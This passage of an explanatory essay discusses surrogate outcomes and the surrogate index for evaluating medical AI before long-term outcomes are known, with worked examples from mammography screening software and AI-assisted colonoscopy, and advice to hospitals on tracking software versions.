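The update therefore improved the AI mainly on cancers that radiologists were finding anyway. Version 2.1 also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled for false alarms, up from 25.2% with version 1.7. These results give little reason to expect version 2.1 to reduce interval cancers much further than version 1.7 did.

Testing the AI on old cases with known outcomes removes the wait, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the AI's scores, because radiologists in 2012 never saw them. This matters because a high score can't prevent anything unless a radiologist acts on it. Another limitation is that the images came from a single manufacturer's machines at two centres.

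### When can an early measure stand in for a late one?

Evaluators who can't wait often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome that matters. In MASAI, cancer detection served as a surrogate for interval cancers, which are themselves a surrogate for deaths.

A good surrogate has to do more than predict the later outcome. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that a surrogate must capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment someone had does not improve our prediction of how they will fare.

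Suppose an AI adjusts patients' blood pressure medication to prevent strokes. Among patients whose blood pressure has come down to 130, 2% of those treated by clinicians have a stroke. The condition is met if 2% of the AI's patients at 130 also have a stroke, and the two groups' stroke rates match at every other blood pressure. It fails if the rate among the AI's patients at 130 is 3%, perhaps because the AI uses a drug combination that makes blood pressure swing during the day. Blood pressure would still predict strokes within each group, but judging the AI by its patients' blood pressure would make it look better than it is.

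Evaluators can't yet check the condition directly, because they would need data on how many strokes the AI's patients had. The condition is more plausible when they use several early measures, because together these are more likely to cover all the ways the AI affects the outcome.

### Combining several early measures

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way of doing this. An evaluator first uses older records to predict the late outcome Y from the early measures S and from what was known about each person beforehand, X, such as age. This prediction is the surrogate index:

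μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The evaluator then calculates the index for everyone in a new randomised trial, whose late outcomes are still unknown, and compares the averages:

effect = average μ(S, X) with the AI − average μ(S, X) without it.

For example, suppose that in the old records, patients with blood pressure 10 points lower had a five-year heart attack risk 1 percentage point lower, and patients with cholesterol 1 unit lower had a risk 2 percentage points lower. In a six-month trial, the AI lowers blood pressure by 5 points and cholesterol by 0.3 units more than clinicians do. The predicted five-year heart attack risk is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 percentage points lower with the AI than with clinicians.

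The method rests on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also sets out:

- The two groups in the trial are comparable. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early measures together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- People with the same early measures and the same background have the same late outcomes in the old records as in the trial.

Athey and colleagues call the last assumption comparability. It is hard to meet with records from the years when people did the work, because drugs, patients and clinicians' habits have all changed since. Unrecorded causes can also bias the estimate. For example, patients who take their tablets reliably may also exercise more, in which case the effect of lower blood pressure alone would look larger in the old records than it is.

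The index shortens the time a hospital must keep a human comparison group, but the hospital still needs one for at least the first six months. A hospital without one can use the index only to compare versions of the AI with each other.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for people on welfare in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the later results aside and tried to recover this figure from the first few quarters, using an index built from records of 13,725 people in three other parts of the state. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the early effect will last:

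| Quarters of data used | Early effect assumed to last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the real effect, while the simpler method's estimate was nearly twice as large because the programme's benefit faded. But after three quarters the index was a third too low, and an evaluator without the nine-year results would not have known that six quarters were enough.

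In tests with six quarters of data, Prentice's condition seemed to hold but comparability did not, since people in Riverside had somewhat different later employment from people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may still have been accurate because a difference that affects everyone equally cancels out when the two groups are compared. Without the comparability assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4, so nearly all of the index's apparent precision comes from its assumptions. Industry experts also warned Sigerson and colleagues that confidence intervals from such an index are often too narrow because they leave out the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

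In the second test of the method, the Netflix comparison, two-week and two-month results nearly always agreed, but agreement was easy because most of the changes had no clear effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* that the two-week index identified only 65% of the changes that were clear successes after two months, but would not have led Netflix to adopt any that turned out to be clearly harmful. That is a good record for choosing what to show on a home page, but a hospital's index would have to predict years ahead.

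### How an AI can break an old link

In colonoscopy, a surrogate that worked well for people can mislead when applied to AI. Endoscopists who find adenomas in more of their patients tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Each additional percentage point in the adenoma detection rate goes with about 3% fewer cancers between examinations, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) estimates that AI raises the rate by 8 points (confidence interval 6 to 10). If the relationship seen before AI still held, there would be about 22% fewer of these cancers (1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22).

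There is good reason to doubt that Prentice's condition holds. An endoscopist with a high detection rate is usually careful in general, and care helps with dangerous growths as well as trivial ones. Suppose a careful endoscopist finds adenomas in 80 more patients per 1,000 than a hasty colleague, and 8 of those patients would otherwise have developed cancer. Suppose an AI also finds adenomas in 80 more patients per 1,000, but most of these adenomas are tiny, and only 2 of the patients would otherwise have developed cancer. The detection rate rises by 8 percentage points in both cases, but the AI prevents a quarter as many cancers. The condition fails in this example because the same detection rate leads to different numbers of cancers depending on whether care or AI raised it.

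The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* warns against treating extra detection as cancer prevention. In the guideline, the AI raised the detection of advanced growths by only 2 points, with an interval from 0 to 4. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan. Detection rose significantly only among people who had already had a positive stool test, mostly because the AI helped find very small adenomas. These patients then needed more frequent check-ups.

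The guideline panel estimated that for every 10,000 people, AI would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths and lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. It had so little confidence in these figures that it made no recommendation for or against the AI. A guideline author quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) called the current software "version 1.0" and wanted a version 4.0 that helps with hard-to-find polyps. If such a version arrives, researchers will need to estimate again how the detection rate relates to cancer, since the relationship could be stronger than for today's software.

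HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that, in one large study, 0.21% of patients examined between 2015 and 2019 developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months later, compared with 0.11% of those examined between 2022 and 2025, after AI had begun to spread. This seems to show that AI is already reducing these cancers, but the study compared periods rather than patients with and without AI, so it has all the weaknesses of a historical control.

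The delay before cancers appear may explain much of the difference. Researchers presented the study in early May 2026, when a patient examined in December 2025 could have been followed for only about five months. Suppose colonoscopies were spread evenly over 2022 to 2025, the records ran to the end of April 2026, and cancers appeared at a steady rate between 6 and 36 months after the procedure. The researchers would have seen only about 65% of the later group's cancers. Unless they corrected for this, the rate would have dropped from 0.21% to about 0.14% even if AI had prevented no cancers.

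Three years may be too short in any case. In a Dutch study with ten years of follow-up, patients of endoscopists with high detection rates were still less likely to develop cancer more than four years after the examination, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*. A large European trial that randomises groups of patients is now measuring how AI affects bowel cancer cases and deaths, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The trial should give a much better answer, but probably about software that clinics will have replaced by then.

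The link between a surrogate and the outcome can also break because developers aim at the surrogate. An expert at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then notifies everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. A company that trains its AI to raise the adenoma detection rate could do the same unintentionally. Athey and colleagues suggest using several surrogates to make this harder. Clickbait, for instance, gets more clicks on an advert but doesn't keep people on the seller's website. In colonoscopy, evaluators could count advanced growths separately from tiny ones.

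### Working with the delay

The comparison has to continue until the outcomes appear. If a hospital enrols patients for one year and the outcome takes two more to appear, it should plan to run the comparison for at least three years and decide at the start who will pay for the third. If it stops early because the first results look good, it loses the outcomes it set out to measure.

Hospitals should also record which version handled each case, along with the date, the alert threshold and whether staff followed the AI's advice. With this record, the hospital in the first example could have traced the missed cancers in month 25 to version 1 and checked whether version 5 makes the same mistake on the same scans. Vendors would have to announce every update.

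Even with good records, one version may handle too few patients to be judged alone. Suppose a hospital can estimate the effect of each six-month version only to within 4 percentage points. If it judges four similar versions together as a family, it has four times as many patients and can estimate their average effect to within 2 points. But an average can hide one bad version. If three versions lower the complication rate by 2 points and the fourth raises it by 2, the family appears to lower it by 1. An average can also hide bio-creep, so the hospital should compare the first and last members of a family directly on stored cases.

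The hospital needs a rule for which versions belong together, and it should write the rule before it sees the outcomes. A version with a small bug fix probably belongs with the one before it, but Transpara 2.1, with a changed architecture and new training data, probably doesn't. The rule should not rely on similar average scores alone, because two versions can score the same cases differently. The two versions of Transpara gave the top score to almost the same number of interval cancers, but 23 of the 200 cancers moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it.

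Slow results are useful even when they arrive late, because they show how good the surrogate was. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least a few long experiments. Suppose the index predicted that version 1 would lower the heart attack risk by 1.1 percentage points, and five years later the true reduction turns out to be 0.4 points. The hospital no longer uses version 1 by then, but it has learned that its index can be far too optimistic, and it should expect a much smaller benefit from its current version than the index predicts.
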